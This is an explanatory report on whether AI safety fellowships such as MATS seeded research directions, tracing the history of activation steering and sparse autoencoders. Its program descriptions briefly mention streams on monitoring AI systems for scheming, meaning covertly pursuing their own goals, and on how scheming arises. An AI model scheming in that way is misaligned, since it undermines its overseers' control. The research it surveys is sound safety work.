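# Whether AI safety fellowship projects have started new research directions

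## What entry programs are and what counts as seeding a research direction

AI safety research tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm through accidents, misuse or goals their developers never intended. Hundreds of people have come into the field through entry programs, which are fellowships, camps and mentored schemes where newcomers do a piece of research, usually under someone who already works in the field. The programs last from a couple of weeks to a year or more. They call their participants scholars, fellows or campers, but this report uses "fellow" for all of them.

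There is little dispute that these programs train people, but it is harder to say whether they also set research agendas. MATS, a program in Berkeley and London, lists on its home page a dozen agendas that its fellows "have helped develop". Two of them have since grown into large areas of work: activation steering, which changes a language model's behaviour by altering its internal numbers while it runs, and sparse autoencoders, which are meant to break those numbers down into readable concepts. But "helped develop" could mean inventing a method or writing a later paper about it. Telling these apart requires knowing something about how fellows get their projects, and defining success strictly enough that a case can fail.

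### How MATS works

MATS started in late 2021 as SERI MATS, short for Stanford Existential Risks Initiative ML Alignment Theory Scholars. The Stanford initiative was one of its two founding organisations. MATS is now an independent nonprofit.

Applicants to MATS first send in a general application and choose one or more tracks, which are broad areas such as empirical research, theory, or policy and governance. Those who get through then apply to streams within a track. A stream is a group of fellows who work on related projects under one mentor or team of mentors, and the mentor's research agenda connects the projects. Some streams add interviews, coding tests or trial tasks. MATS compares this process to applying to PhD supervisors, and the comparison is apt because a fellow normally signs up to a mentor's agenda before having a project.

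The main phase is 10 to 12 weeks of full-time research. Fellows meet their mentor for at least an hour a week and exchange messages in between. Most also meet weekly with a research manager, a staff member who tracks progress and helps when a project gets stuck. Fellows traditionally write a research plan midway and present their results at a symposium at the end.

After that they can apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months. According to MATS (2026), about three quarters of fellows continue into the extension, and it accounts for roughly 60% of the time fellows spend in the program. So a paper published nine months after the symposium may well be program work. Earlier cohorts had less time. SERI MATS (2022) offered six weeks of part-time online training, eight weeks in Berkeley and a possible two-month extension, and SERI MATS (2023) offered four weeks of training, two months in Berkeley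 and an extension of about four months.

The way projects are chosen has changed slightly over the years. In the winter 2022 cohort, mentors chose the initial direction and expected fellows to develop their own over time, though an outstanding applicant could propose a project independent of any mentor. By summer 2023, mentors and fellows usually chose the project together, and that is still roughly the official description.

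In practice, who chooses a project's direction depends on the stream, according to the descriptions MATS published for its autumn 2026 cohort. In the stream run jointly by mentors from the AI company Anthropic, the mentors pitch projects in the first week, fellows may pitch their own, and everyone gets about a week to try things out. From the second week, each fellow works on an assigned project, and the mentor who pitched it has the main say on its milestones. In a stream on monitoring AI systems for scheming (covertly pursuing goals of their own), all the fellows work on a single project but have a lot of freedom over where it goes. In another stream, on how scheming might arise, the mentors set the high-level direction.

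Neel Nanda runs Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, which studies how neural networks compute their outputs. Applicants to his MATS stream spend 12 to 20 hours on a research problem of their own choosing, according to *Neel Nanda MATS applications open (due Aug 29)*. About 32 of them go on to a five-week online phase, and about eight of those to the in-person program, where they work in pairs. On paper, this is the most open of these arrangements, but Nanda supplies a long list of suggested problems and says he will be more excited by applications that match his interests. He describes his main job as lending fellows his "research taste", which includes helping them choose a good problem. He also says he loves being surprised by something new. An idea from this stream could be the fellow's, the mentor's or a mixture, and we can't tell which from the format alone.

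### Who chooses the project in other programs

AI Safety Camp has no mentors in the MATS sense. At the first camp, in Gran Canaria in April 2018, participants proposed the topics themselves and formed teams around the most popular ones, according to Linda Linsefors, who started the project, and her co-author. The camp has since moved online and become more structured. For the 2026 edition, it asked people with some research experience to propose and lead projects. Their ideas did not have to be original, as long as they understood them and cited the source. The organisers helped improve the proposals and selected among them. Other participants then applied to join the selected projects, and each lead picked a team.

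The MIRI Summer Fellows Program was much shorter. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the mathematical foundations of AI alignment, ran it with the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which teaches reasoning skills. CFAR (2015) announced the first one as a three-week summer program. By 2019 it was a two-week retreat. CFAR and MIRI's *MIRI Summer Fellows Program applications open* described an introduction to MIRI's view of the problem, followed by several days in which participants and MIRI staff would work on open research questions together. The announcement mentions neither individual mentors nor assigned projects, but participants would still have learned about those questions largely from MIRI's perspective.

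PIBBSS, now Principles of Intelligence, recruits researchers from fields such as neuroscience, evolutionary biology and philosophy to apply their knowledge to AI safety. Applicants do not need a project in advance. In the process that PIBBSS (2026) describes, they develop a proposal and find a mentor over several rounds of interviews. In 2023 PIBBSS took 18 fellows and 11 mentors. A handful of the fellows pursued their own research without a mentor, and the organisers set a fairly high bar for this.

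Of the entry programs, the Anthropic Fellows Program is the most closely tied to the host organization's plans. Fellows spend four months on empirical questions that fit Anthropic's overall research priorities. Mentors pitch ideas, and fellows choose one to develop with them.

When mentors pitch the projects, a fellow's work will mostly extend an existing agenda unless something unplanned happens. AI Safety Camp and PIBBSS leave more room for outsiders' questions, but that doesn't make their projects more likely to spread, because a mentor at a large laboratory brings an audience that a volunteer project lead usually lacks.

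### Four tests for seeding

A project seeds a research direction if it produces early work that leads others to take up a direction they were not already pursuing. A direction here means a question or method that several groups pursue over time, so a single paper is not one, however good it is. The four tests for whether a project seeded a direction are novelty, program role, uptake and dependence.

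The novelty test is whether a project's question or method lay outside the existing work of its mentor and of other groups. A project can be new relative to one but not the other. *Team Shard*, the MATS recruiting page for a stream led by Alex Turner and Alex Cloud, claims that the stream creates "qualitatively new methods and fields of inquiry", with steering vectors as the first example. It also says that shard theory, an account of how values form that Turner helped to formulate, helped lead to steering vectors. If both claims are right, the method was new to everyone else but grew out of ideas the mentor already had. Steering vectors would then be an achievement for the stream but weaker evidence that the program is a source of new agendas.

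Program role depends on whether fellows did the work during the program, including any extension, or only before or after it. The distinction matters because good programs select capable people, some of whom arrive with a project half done, and alumni go on publishing for years. Author lists are partial evidence. A paper on steering vectors by Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues has six authors. MATS marks four of them as its fellows, and the other two, Evan Hubinger and Turner, were MATS mentors in 2023. Fellows clearly had a large part in the project, but the author list doesn't show whose idea it was.

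Uptake requires that other groups changed what they worked on. A mention in a list of related work doesn't count for much. A fellow who takes a job at a laboratory and continues the same project there doesn't quite count either, because the direction has spread only through one person's career. The best evidence is a group with no tie to the program dropping other work to pursue the idea.

Dependence is the hardest of the four. A direction meets it only if it would not have appeared at about the same time anyway. "About the same time" is necessarily vague. Because the field moves so fast, an independent version within a few months is strong evidence against dependence, while one that appears two years later is hardly any evidence against it. Anything in between is a judgement call.

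An invented example shows why the fourth test is needed. Ana spends a summer fellowship on translation software, which her mentor has never studied. She finds a method that takes little computation to detect when the software is guessing, and posts it in September. Nobody has published anything like it, and within a year six groups have put other projects aside to work on it. Ana's project passes the tests of novelty, program role and uptake. But in October a university laboratory that had never heard of her posted the same method, from a project it had begun in the spring. Without Ana's project, the six groups would have read the October paper and started a month later. She still seeded the direction, because the groups read her post, but the program advanced the field's work by only about a month.

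If the laboratory had instead started its project after hearing Ana give a talk in July, its paper would be an early case of uptake. It would not be evidence against dependence, even though the dates of both papers would be unchanged.

### What the evidence can establish

Publication dates show the order in which ideas became public and the latest date by which each idea existed. AI safety researchers often post results on a forum months before the formal paper, so the earliest post gives the better date. Dates don't show when a group began work or what it had heard from others. If another group independently published a similar idea at about the same time, that is strong evidence that the research direction didn't depend on the fellowship project. The absence of such a group is only modest evidence that it did, because a group that finds that another has published first may quietly drop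 its project.

Authors' own accounts are often the only source on whose idea something was and whether anyone had planned it. But people misremember and have reasons to tell a good story, and authors know their own path far better than they know what everyone else would have done. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the alignment organisation Apollo Research, says on the MATS home page that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS", because the program let Apollo's founders get to know each other and each other's work. This is decent evidence about how the organisation began, since a founder knows how he met his colleagues. But he is not much better placed than an informed outsider to judge whether someone else would have done Apollo's research by now.

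Citations and follow-up work are evidence of uptake. A citation count measures reach, but it doesn't distinguish groups that changed course from groups that only added a reference. Better evidence includes follow-up papers from unconnected teams, software that other people use, and methods that companies apply to their own models. None of this is evidence of dependence, because in the invented example the October paper would have drawn much the same following.

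Program records show who attended, when and under whom, which is mostly enough to establish a program's role in a project. Programs' descriptions of the research need more careful reading, because they are written partly to attract applicants and funders. Alumni surveys can ask people what they would have done without the program, but the answers concern their careers, not whether someone else would have done the same research. A fellow might owe their career to a program and still have worked on a problem that other groups were about to solve.

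### Activations, the residual stream, features and superposition

The two longest cases concern the inside of language models. A language model is a neural network, a very long sequence of arithmetic operations that turns a text into a prediction of what comes next. Its weights are numbers that are adjusted during training and then stay the same for every input. As the network processes a text, it also computes numbers called activations, which differ from text to text. If the network has computed that a sentence is in French, that information is somewhere in the activations.

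Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector (an ordered list of numbers, often several thousand long) at each token's position. It then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer reads the vectors, computes something from them and adds the result back in:

new vector = old vector + what the layer computed

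This running total is the residual stream. Every layer takes it as input and adds to it, so it is a natural place to look for the information the model is using, and to intervene by adding another vector. Panickssery and colleagues compute that vector as the average difference between the model's activations on examples that show some behaviour and on examples that show its opposite.

A vector of *n* numbers can be thought of as an arrow in *n*-dimensional space. A feature is a direction in that space that corresponds to a recognisable concept or property. The dot product measures how strongly a feature is present by multiplying the activation vector and the feature's direction number by number and adding up the products. If the result is high for French text and near zero for everything else, that direction is a feature for French. Anthropic has used such directions, found in the residual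 stream of its model Claude 3 Sonnet, to study and steer how the model handles social bias and political ideology.

A neuron, a single unit in the network, often responds to several unrelated things, so its activation doesn't reliably show whether one particular feature is present. The leading hypothesis for why, called superposition, is that the network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. This could work like arrows on a flat sheet of paper, where only two directions can be at right angles but three arrows fit if they are 120 degrees apart. Each arrow then has a dot product of −0.5 with the other two. When one feature is active at strength 1, the readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and the network can recover the right answer by ignoring negative values. When two are active, each reads only 0.5. When all three are active, they cancel to zero and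 the information is lost.

The trick works as long as few features are active at a time, which is plausible for language because most concepts are irrelevant to most sentences. Thousands of dimensions leave room for vastly more directions that are nearly at right angles, and the interference can be much smaller. The drawback is that nobody can read the features off neuron by neuron. A sparse autoencoder is a small network designed to recover them, and it relies on the same rarity. It learns to rebuild each activation vector from a few active units of a large dictionary, and researchers hope that each unit will match one feature.

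## The publication record on activation steering

The steering research in Alex Turner's MATS stream began in January 2023 with a small neural network that solves mazes. By August 2024 it had led to an award-winning conference paper on Llama 2, a language model from Meta. Most of the work in between appeared first as forum posts and later as papers. The early publications list who did what, so we can separate Turner's ideas from those of his fellows fairly well.

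### The cheese vector

The network moves a simulated mouse through a maze. At each step it takes in an image of the maze and outputs probabilities for going up, down, left or right or staying put. Lauro Langosco and colleagues, not Turner's team, had trained it for a project that began at AI Safety Camp. It has about 3.5 million weights in 15 layers, which makes it tiny compared with a modern language model.

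During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the top-right 5 × 5 squares of the maze, and the network earned a reward when the mouse reached it. In later tests, the cheese could be anywhere, and the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top-right corner. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that a system capably pursues a goal its designers did not intend.

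Turner saw this as a good test case for shard theory. According to the theory, a trained system has several goals, or shards, and past rewards help predict which will be active in a given situation. A mouse that goes for the cheese in some mazes and the corner in others fits the theory. The theory also gives a reason to look for goals in the activations. If the situation determines which goal is active, the activations must carry that information, because they change with the situation and the weights do not. Editing the activations might therefore switch the goal without retraining.

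The team published its first results in March 2023 in *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, a forum post by Turner, his fellows Ulisse Mini and Peli Grietzer, and two independent researchers. One reader commented that he couldn't see what the work had to do with shard theory. Turner replied that without the theory he would not have tried the project or its interventions. Before the project began, he had also proposed testing a prediction that the straight-line distance to the cheese affects the mouse's choice even after accounting for path length, and the test confirmed it. Still, the steering method assumes only that the activations contain something about the goal and that simple arithmetic can change it, which is a much weaker assumption than shard theory.

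The team computed what they called the cheese vector by putting the mouse at its starting square and running the network on the same maze twice, once with cheese and once without. They recorded the activations about halfway through the network and subtracted those without cheese from those with it. In the post's toy version with two activations, the maze with cheese gives (1, 3) and the maze without it gives (0, 2), so the cheese vector is (1, 1). The real vector has 32,768 entries. The team then subtracted the cheese vector from the activations at every later step, wherever the mouse was.

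Subtracting (1, 1) from (1, 3) restores the activations for a maze without cheese, but only at the starting square. The activations are different elsewhere in the maze, so the same subtraction was not guaranteed to do anything sensible there.

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues published the full write-up, *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, in October 2023. They tested the vector in 100 mazes, at the square where the path to the cheese splits from the path to the corner. Subtracting the vector made the mouse much less likely to turn towards the cheese. Adding it had no effect, and the team could not fully explain why. Random numbers of similar size made the mouse's behaviour incoherent, so the direction of the vector mattered.

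It is less clear whether this changed the mouse's goal. Grietzer suggested that the vector hides the cheese at one spot in the network's view of the maze. If so, a vector from one maze should work in another only when the cheese is in about the same place, which is what the team found. In many mazes, though not all, the mouse also behaved exactly as if there were no cheese. Hiding an object from a network is a smaller achievement than changing what it pursues. Replying to a similar point in the comments, Turner said that changing where the mouse "thinks" the cheese is counts as part of changing its motivation, because any motivation must eventually reduce to simple mechanisms like this one.

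A second vector followed on 31 March 2023. Turner took the difference in activations between a normal maze and one whose open path reached further towards the top-right corner. Adding this vector drew the mouse to the corner, but subtracting it had no effect. Adding the corner vector while subtracting the cheese vector produced both effects. The cheese vector method worked on nearly all of the other networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained with different cheese placements. The main exception was a network that never went out of its way for cheese.

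By then Turner was considering language models, as he had been since the first weeks of the project. He conjectured that one could deeply change a model's behaviour by running it on prompts that lead to nice and not-nice answers, taking the difference in activations as a "niceness vector" and adding it to later runs. In January, after seeing the cheese vector work in a few mazes, he had put the chance that this kind of editing would work on language models at 60%. He lowered it to 35% on 4 March, after other vectors had failed in the maze, and raised it to 65% five days later.

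### Activation addition on GPT-2-XL

On 13 May 2023 the team published its first results on GPT-2-XL, a language model with 1.5 billion weights that OpenAI released in 2019. The team called the method activation addition.

It starts with two short prompts that differ in the property the user wants to change. The model processes each prompt, and the user stores its residual stream just before a chosen layer. Subtracting one set of stored vectors from the other gives the steering vector. The user then multiplies the steering vector by a number, the coefficient, and adds the result to the residual stream just before the same layer while the model processes a new prompt. The remaining layers run as usual. If *h* is the residual stream just before the chosen layer and *c* is the coefficient, then:

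h(steered) = h(new prompt) + c × [h(first prompt) − h(second prompt)]

The post explains this with a simplified example about weddings, in which the vector at each position is a single number instead of 1,600 and there is one steering prompt instead of two. The new prompt is "I love dogs". GPT-2-XL splits it into four tokens, a start-of-text marker and the three words. Just before layer 6, the values at "I", "love" and "dogs" are 20, 35 and 5.

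The steering prompt "wedding" has two tokens, the opening marker and the word itself. Their values just before layer 6, −10 and 36, form the steering vector. With a coefficient of 1, adding this vector to "I love dogs" lowers the value at the marker by 10 and raises the value at "I" from 20 to 56. The values at "love" and "dogs" are still 35 and 5 at this point. But each position in a transformer can draw on earlier positions, so the later layers carry the change forward until it affects the model's prediction of the next word. With a coefficient of 2, the additions would be −20 and 72.

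Steering with a single prompt works badly in practice. The team tried to make text more loving by adding only the activations for "Love", with little success. Subtracting the activations for "Hate" as well worked much better, probably because it removes the many things the two prompts share that have nothing to do with love. The clearest example is the opening marker, which has the same activations in both prompts because nothing comes before it, so they cancel to zero.

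The best-known example takes the difference between the activations for "Love" and "Hate", multiplies it by 5, and adds it before layer 6 on the prompt "I hate you because". GPT-2-XL continued the prompt with an insult when unsteered, but with steering it wrote "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". The team picked this example from 30 attempts, and the other examples in the post are the best of three, so typical results were less striking. Still, it is odd that the method works at all, because the added numbers can be much larger than the activations already there. For a vector made from "Anger" minus "Calm" with a coefficient of 10, they were nearly ten times as large.

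### Tests and failures

Hand-picked examples don't show whether steering damages the model, so the team also measured perplexity, which is low when a model predicts a text well. They had GPT-4 write about the wedding and shipping industries, then compared GPT-2-XL's perplexity on each sentence with and without a "weddings" vector. When they added the vector before any of layers 10 to 17, perplexity fell on the wedding sentences and did not rise on the shipping sentences. When they added it before layer 9, the model became somewhat worse at predicting text about shipping.

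The team tested whether the vector just acts like an extra word in the prompt by putting the word "weddings" in front of each sentence and leaving the activations alone. The word lowered perplexity on wedding sentences to 0.890 of its normal value but raised it to 1.132 on unrelated ones. The vector, added before layer 16, gave 0.875 and 0.994, so it lowered perplexity slightly more on wedding sentences and barely changed it on unrelated ones. The team acknowledged that nobody would write such a clumsy prompt to get text about weddings. The test is good evidence that steering differs from inserting a word, but not that it beats a well-written instruction.

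Another vector, made from the word "worst", was less precise. It lowered perplexity most on negative reviews of a Las Vegas buffet, as the team had hoped, but also lowered it on neutral and positive reviews.

In August 2023, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues released *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*. They found that adding the wedding vector at the best layer raised the share of GPT-2-XL's texts containing words about weddings from about 2% to more than 90%. The vector had almost no effect on the model's answers to a large set of general-knowledge questions. This suggests that steering has few side effects, but only for a harmless topic and simple recall. They did not test how steering affects reasoning.

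A later version of the paper adds experiments on newer models, including Meta's LLaMA-3, and claims state-of-the-art results at turning negative film reviews positive. Steering raised the share of positive continuations from 42% to 67% on LLaMA-3, and from 45% to 56% on an older model called OPT. But a competing method had reached 62% on OPT, so the state-of-the-art claim depends on using a newer model. The competing method's text was much less fluent, which counts in favour of steering. Steering reduced toxic language only slightly, with the average toxicity score falling from 0.134 to 0.112 on OPT and from 0.114 to 0.108 on LLaMA-3.

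The team reported several failures and limitations. They spent about an hour looking for a vector that would make GPT-2-XL speak French and did not find one. They also could not make the model follow a rule such as saying a special phrase after every mention of a goose. "Anger" minus "Calm" worked, but the same words in lower case did not, although the vectors were of similar size. One wedding vector made the model produce nonsense at a coefficient of 100, while the anger vector still gave readable text at 2,000, and the team did not know why. Adding a vector at the end of the prompt also tended to break the text. Users have to choose the layer and coefficient by trial and error. They also need access to the model's activations, which companies that sell access to their models generally don't provide.

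### Contrastive activation addition on Llama 2

A steering vector made from a single pair of prompts captures every difference between them, including irrelevant ones. "Love" and "Hate", for example, differ in spelling and frequency of use as well as in sentiment. The obvious remedy is to average over many pairs, which Turner's team listed in May 2023 among the things it had not yet tried.

*Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) is the six-author paper from the previous section. Nina Rimsky now publishes as Nina Panickssery. The preprint appeared in December 2023, and a forum post followed on 2 January 2024. The Association for Computational Linguistics published the paper at its annual conference in August 2024, where it won an Outstanding Paper Award.

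Each pair consists of a positive and a negative example of some behaviour. The two prompts contain the same multiple-choice question and differ only in the answer at the end, so almost everything except the behaviour cancels out. The usual place to read the activations is the last token, because by then the model has processed the whole prompt, as *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) explains. For *N* pairs, the steering vector at a given layer is the average difference:

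v = (1/N) × sum over all pairs of [h(positive example) − h(negative example)]

Suppose activations have only two numbers, the first tracking the behaviour and the second tracking something irrelevant, such as the topic. One pair gives a difference of (2, 3) and another gives (2, −3). Either pair alone would steer the topic more than the behaviour, but their average, (2, 0), steers only the behaviour. Real differences don't cancel this neatly. The December 2023 preprint describes using hundreds of varied pairs to reduce the noise.

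The team also changed where the vector is added, from the first few positions of the prompt in activation addition to every position after the user's prompt. The new method therefore acts on the model's answer as the model writes it. In the notation of *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024), each activation vector *v* becomes *v* + α*r*, where *r* is the average difference and α is the strength. A positive α increases the behaviour and a negative α reduces it. Later researchers have criticised the method for adding the same vector whether the model already shows the behaviour strongly or not at all.

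Rimsky and colleagues tested the method on Llama 2 Chat, the version of Llama 2 that Meta had trained for conversation. The behaviours they steered included hallucination (making up facts) and refusal (declining requests). They measured the effects on the model's answers to multiple-choice and open-ended questions. Steering changed the model's behaviour significantly and reduced its general abilities only slightly.

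It also added to the effect of finetuning (further training on examples) and of system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model). This is probably the most important result for practical use. A developer who wants a model to make up fewer facts can already say so in the system prompt or finetune the model, so a steering vector that only duplicated those effects would be of little use.

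### Was it new?

In May 2023, Turner's team claimed only to be the first to steer a language model by adding vectors to its activations without using optimisation to find the vectors.

The closest earlier work is *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, which Nishant Subramani, Nivedita Suresh and Matthew Peters posted in May 2022, a year before the GPT-2-XL post. Turner and colleagues take the term "steering vector" from this paper. Subramani's group worked with a small version of GPT-2. They chose a sentence, started from a random vector, and adjusted it step by step until adding it made the model produce that sentence. They could then turn negative sentences positive by adding and subtracting the resulting vectors. In 2023, Evan Hernandez and colleagues changed a larger model's stored facts, also by adding vectors found through optimisation.

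The idea of getting the vector by subtraction is older still and comes from work on image models. Anders Larsen and colleagues used it in 2015. In 2016 Tom White computed a "smile vector" by averaging a model's internal vectors for smiling faces and subtracting the average for faces without a smile. Adding it to another face made that face smile. Because women in his dataset smiled more often than men, the vector also made faces more feminine until he balanced the two groups by sex. Contrastive activation addition applies essentially the same formula to a language model, using matched pairs instead of balanced groups to limit such unwanted differences.

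Both halves of the method therefore existed by 2022. The new part was taking the difference between two ordinary prompts and using it to steer a language model's text. This had two advantages. The team could find a vector in minutes, whereas Subramani's method needed a new optimisation for each one. The new approach also gave better evidence about how the model works. An optimiser can search until it finds some vector that has the desired effect, however strange, whereas a difference between two prompts works only if the model already represents the property as something close to a direction.

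In a later comment on the March 2023 post, Turner wrote that he had predicted the importance of steering "well before anyone ran LLM steering vectors". That claim is too strong, because Subramani's group had run them eight months before the cheese vector. The team's publications make a narrower claim that is much better supported.

Activation steering did not stay unusual for long. In June 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues at Harvard published *Inference-Time Intervention*, a method for making language models more truthful. They trained simple classifiers on the activations of attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between positions, to find heads whose activations distinguish true statements from false ones. They then shifted those activations in the direction associated with true statements as the model generated text. Forum readers were commenting on the paper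 by 12 June, 30 days after the GPT-2-XL post.

Turner and colleagues class both methods as getting their vectors from differences between prompts, although Li's group needed dozens of labelled examples and dealt only with truthfulness, while Turner's needed only one pair of prompts. They also describe Li's work as independent, and there is little reason to doubt this, since it weakens their own claim to priority. Li's group had very likely started before the GPT-2-XL post, because a month is very short for designing, running and writing up such a study. By the standard set out in the previous section, this is strong evidence that language-model steering of this general kind did not depend on the MATS stream.

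Andy Zou and colleagues introduced representation engineering in October 2023, a broader programme with a range of techniques for finding directions that represent concepts such as honesty and for steering models with them, with or without optimisation. The paper is less informative about whether later work depended on earlier work. It appeared nearly five months after the GPT-2-XL post, which could therefore have influenced it, but Turner and colleagues say only that it followed their work. The paper does show that steering was already an active topic outside the entry programs by the end of 2023, when the Llama 2 preprint appeared.

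### The mentor's ideas and the fellows' work

The maze study easily passes the test of program role. The team completed it under SERI MATS 3.0, the winter 2022 cohort, and the program supported both Mini and Grietzer. But the central idea came from their mentor, Turner. The March post credits him with the cheese vector, and he had been inspired by earlier work on a "truth vector" in language models. The author order of the October paper could easily mislead readers about this, because Mini and Grietzer come first and Turner last. According to the paper's contribution statement, Turner proposed the project, supervised it and suggested the cheese vector.

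The fellows also contributed ideas. Mini came up with the plots of the mouse's preferred moves at every square, which quickly corrected some of the team's wrong beliefs about its behaviour. Grietzer examined the parts of the network that the cheese vector changed and found a grid of activations, channel 55, with positive values at the cheese's location. Turner then guessed that moving those values would move the mouse. Setting a single activation out of 32,768 to a high value often drew the mouse to the matching part of the maze. Turner produced the corner vector himself, but he started from Grietzer's observation that the closer the open path ends to the corner, the more often the mouse goes there. Lisa Thiergart, another fellow in the stream, had looked for such a vector before him.

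The fellows did a smaller share of the work on GPT-2-XL. The contribution list credits Turner with the idea of activation addition and with many of the experiments and vectors. Thiergart thought of varying the vector's position and ran that experiment, and Mini handled infrastructure and tried other models. Monte MacDiarmid wrote most of the code and David Udell wrote much of the post; the maze credits list both as independent researchers. Gavin Leech of the University of Bristol joined as an author for the August paper and wrote most of its text. Juan Vazquez ran the LLaMA-3 and OPT experiments for the later version and became its seventh author.

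Of the seven authors in the current version, only Mini lists MATS as his affiliation. Thiergart appears under MIRI, but Turner and Cloud list her as a fellow from the same cohort as Mini. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to individual researchers, funded the GPT-2-XL post and gave Turner a grant for part of the maze work. Turner and Cloud count the GPT-2-XL work among the outputs of their MATS stream, which is reasonable because it grew directly out of the maze project. But a mentor did this work with outside funding and several collaborators, two of whom were his fellows.

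The Llama 2 paper was much more the fellows' own work. Its four fellows, Rimsky, Nick Gabrieli, Julian Schulz and Meg Tong, come first in the author list, ahead of the two mentors. Schulz had already given feedback on the GPT-2-XL post, which quotes his explanation of why shard theory would make steering possible. The question, the basic method and the suggestion to average came from Turner's earlier work. The fellows added evidence that steering works on a modern chat model, for behaviours that matter to safety, and on top of the methods developers already use.

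## The publication record on sparse autoencoders

Researchers building a steering vector must first choose which property to change. With a sparse autoencoder, they can instead search a model's activations for recurring directions and work out afterwards what each one means. On 15 September 2023, a team that included one MATS fellow published a paper applying this method to language models. Anthropic published a very similar study 19 days later, and both teams knew of the same earlier report. This is strong evidence that the research direction did not depend on MATS, though the fellow's team still did useful work.

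### How a sparse autoencoder works

The autoencoder learns from activation vectors that researchers collect by running a language model over a large amount of text. The language model itself stays unchanged. For each activation vector *x*, the first half of the autoencoder, the encoder, computes a list of numbers *c*, with one number for each feature in its dictionary. The second half, the decoder, tries to rebuild *x* from *c*. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, used this version:

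c = ReLU(Mx + b)

rebuilt x = Mᵀc

*M* is a table of numbers, and each of its rows is one feature, a direction of length 1. *Mx* is the list of dot products between *x* and the features. The encoder adds an adjustable number, the bias, to each dot product, and the ReLU function replaces negative results with zero. The decoder then multiplies every feature by its number in *c* and adds up the results. Training adjusts *M* and *b* to make the following loss as small as possible:

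loss = ‖x − rebuilt x‖² + α‖c‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original vector and the rebuilt one. The second is the L1 penalty, α times the sum of the numbers in *c*, where α is a constant the researchers choose.

Suppose the dictionary's features are the three arrows from the first section, (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), and the biases are zero. The activation vector is (2, 0), so the first feature is active at strength 2. Its dot products with the features are 2, −1 and −1. ReLU sets the negative ones to zero, which gives *c* = (2, 0, 0), and the decoder returns exactly (2, 0). With α set to 1, the loss is 0 + 2 = 2.

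The penalty matters because the same vector can be written in other ways. The second and third features add up to (−1, 0), so three times the first feature plus one of each of the others also gives (2, 0). This reconstruction is just as good, but its penalty is 5 instead of 2. Without the penalty, training would not favor the description that uses one feature over the one that uses three. The features must also have length 1. Otherwise, training could make them longer and the numbers in *c* smaller, which would reduce the penalty without making anything sparser.

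The penalty also tends to make the autoencoder underestimate how active a feature is. If the bias in the example were −0.5, the first number in *c* would be 1.5 and the rebuilt vector (1.5, 0). The reconstruction error would rise to 0.25, but the penalty would fall to 1.5, giving a total of 1.75, which is lower than the correct answer's 2. In practice α is much smaller (Cunningham's team used 0.00086 for its main comparison), and some later designs control the number of active features directly, including the one that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues proposed at OpenAI in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). The basic arrangement of encoder, decoder and sparsity constraint has lasted, and *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) still describes it in nearly the same form.

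### From a hypothesis to an interim report

The underlying problem, sparse dictionary learning, is much older than language models. Bruno Olshausen and David Field studied it in 1997 as a strategy the visual cortex might use. Subramanian and colleagues later trained a sparse autoencoder on word embeddings, which are vectors that represent individual words. In 2021, Zeyu Yun and colleagues applied dictionary learning to the residual stream of a transformer, though with fewer features than the stream had dimensions.

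Superposition gave researchers a reason to look for more features than a model has dimensions. In September 2022, Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic published *Toy Models of Superposition*, which showed that superposition can arise when a small network trains on sparse features. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) write in *Towards Monosemanticity* that the earlier paper described three ways to deal with superposition: building models without it, using dictionary learning to find the features in an ordinary model, or combining the two. So Anthropic had publicly suggested dictionary learning for this purpose well before any fellow worked on it.

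Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge took up the suggestion at Conjecture, an AI safety company, and published an interim report, *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, in late 2022. They began with synthetic data because nobody has a list of a language model's true features, which would be needed to check directly whether a method has found them. They drew 512 random directions in a 256-dimensional space to serve as the features, and made each artificial activation vector by adding up a few of them at varying strengths. Some features appeared more often than others, and some tended to appear together, as they presumably do in language.

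The team trained the autoencoder only on the finished vectors. To score it, they took each true feature, found the learned feature closest to it in direction, and averaged the similarities, so a perfect dictionary would score 1. The autoencoder recovered the true features almost completely. This slightly surprised the team, who had thought it might rebuild the vectors well while learning the wrong features. The method worked over nearly a tenfold range of penalties and with dictionaries up to eight times larger than necessary.

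The results were much less clear on a real language model, a small six-layer one that the team had trained itself. If two dictionaries of different sizes both find the true features, they should largely agree, but here they often learned quite different ones. The team couldn't tell whether the dictionaries were too small, the training was too short, or real activations differed from the synthetic ones. They also wondered whether the method would take too much computation to be useful on the largest models. They published anyway so that others could start building on the synthetic results.

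Sharkey, Braun and Millidge followed up soon afterwards with *Minor sparse coding update*, which presented work from January and February 2023 on an even smaller language model, whose residual stream had only 16 numbers. The results looked much more like those from the synthetic data. This was encouraging, but little can be learned from such a tiny model about the language models people use.

### Replication before the program

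Hoagy Cunningham and Logan Riggs, who also publishes as Logan Smith, picked up the project in the lead-up to the summer 2023 cohort of SERI MATS. They repeated the synthetic-data experiments and put their code on GitHub, because Conjecture's was proprietary. About two weeks later, they had also repeated the follow-up work, on a small transformer with a 32-dimensional residual stream. They again found many more recurring features than dimensions, and most of the features they examined seemed to have a clear theme.

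Cunningham and Riggs also removed a flaw in the original method. Sharkey's team had divided the L1 penalty by the size of the dictionary, so doubling the dictionary halved the penalty on the same activations. This made larger dictionaries seem to need a larger α. A reader had suspected a similar problem when the Conjecture report came out, but Sharkey defended the choice, which he later called "pretty silly". With help from a diagram by their collaborator Robert Huben, Cunningham and Riggs stopped dividing by dictionary size and found that a single α worked across a broad range of sizes.

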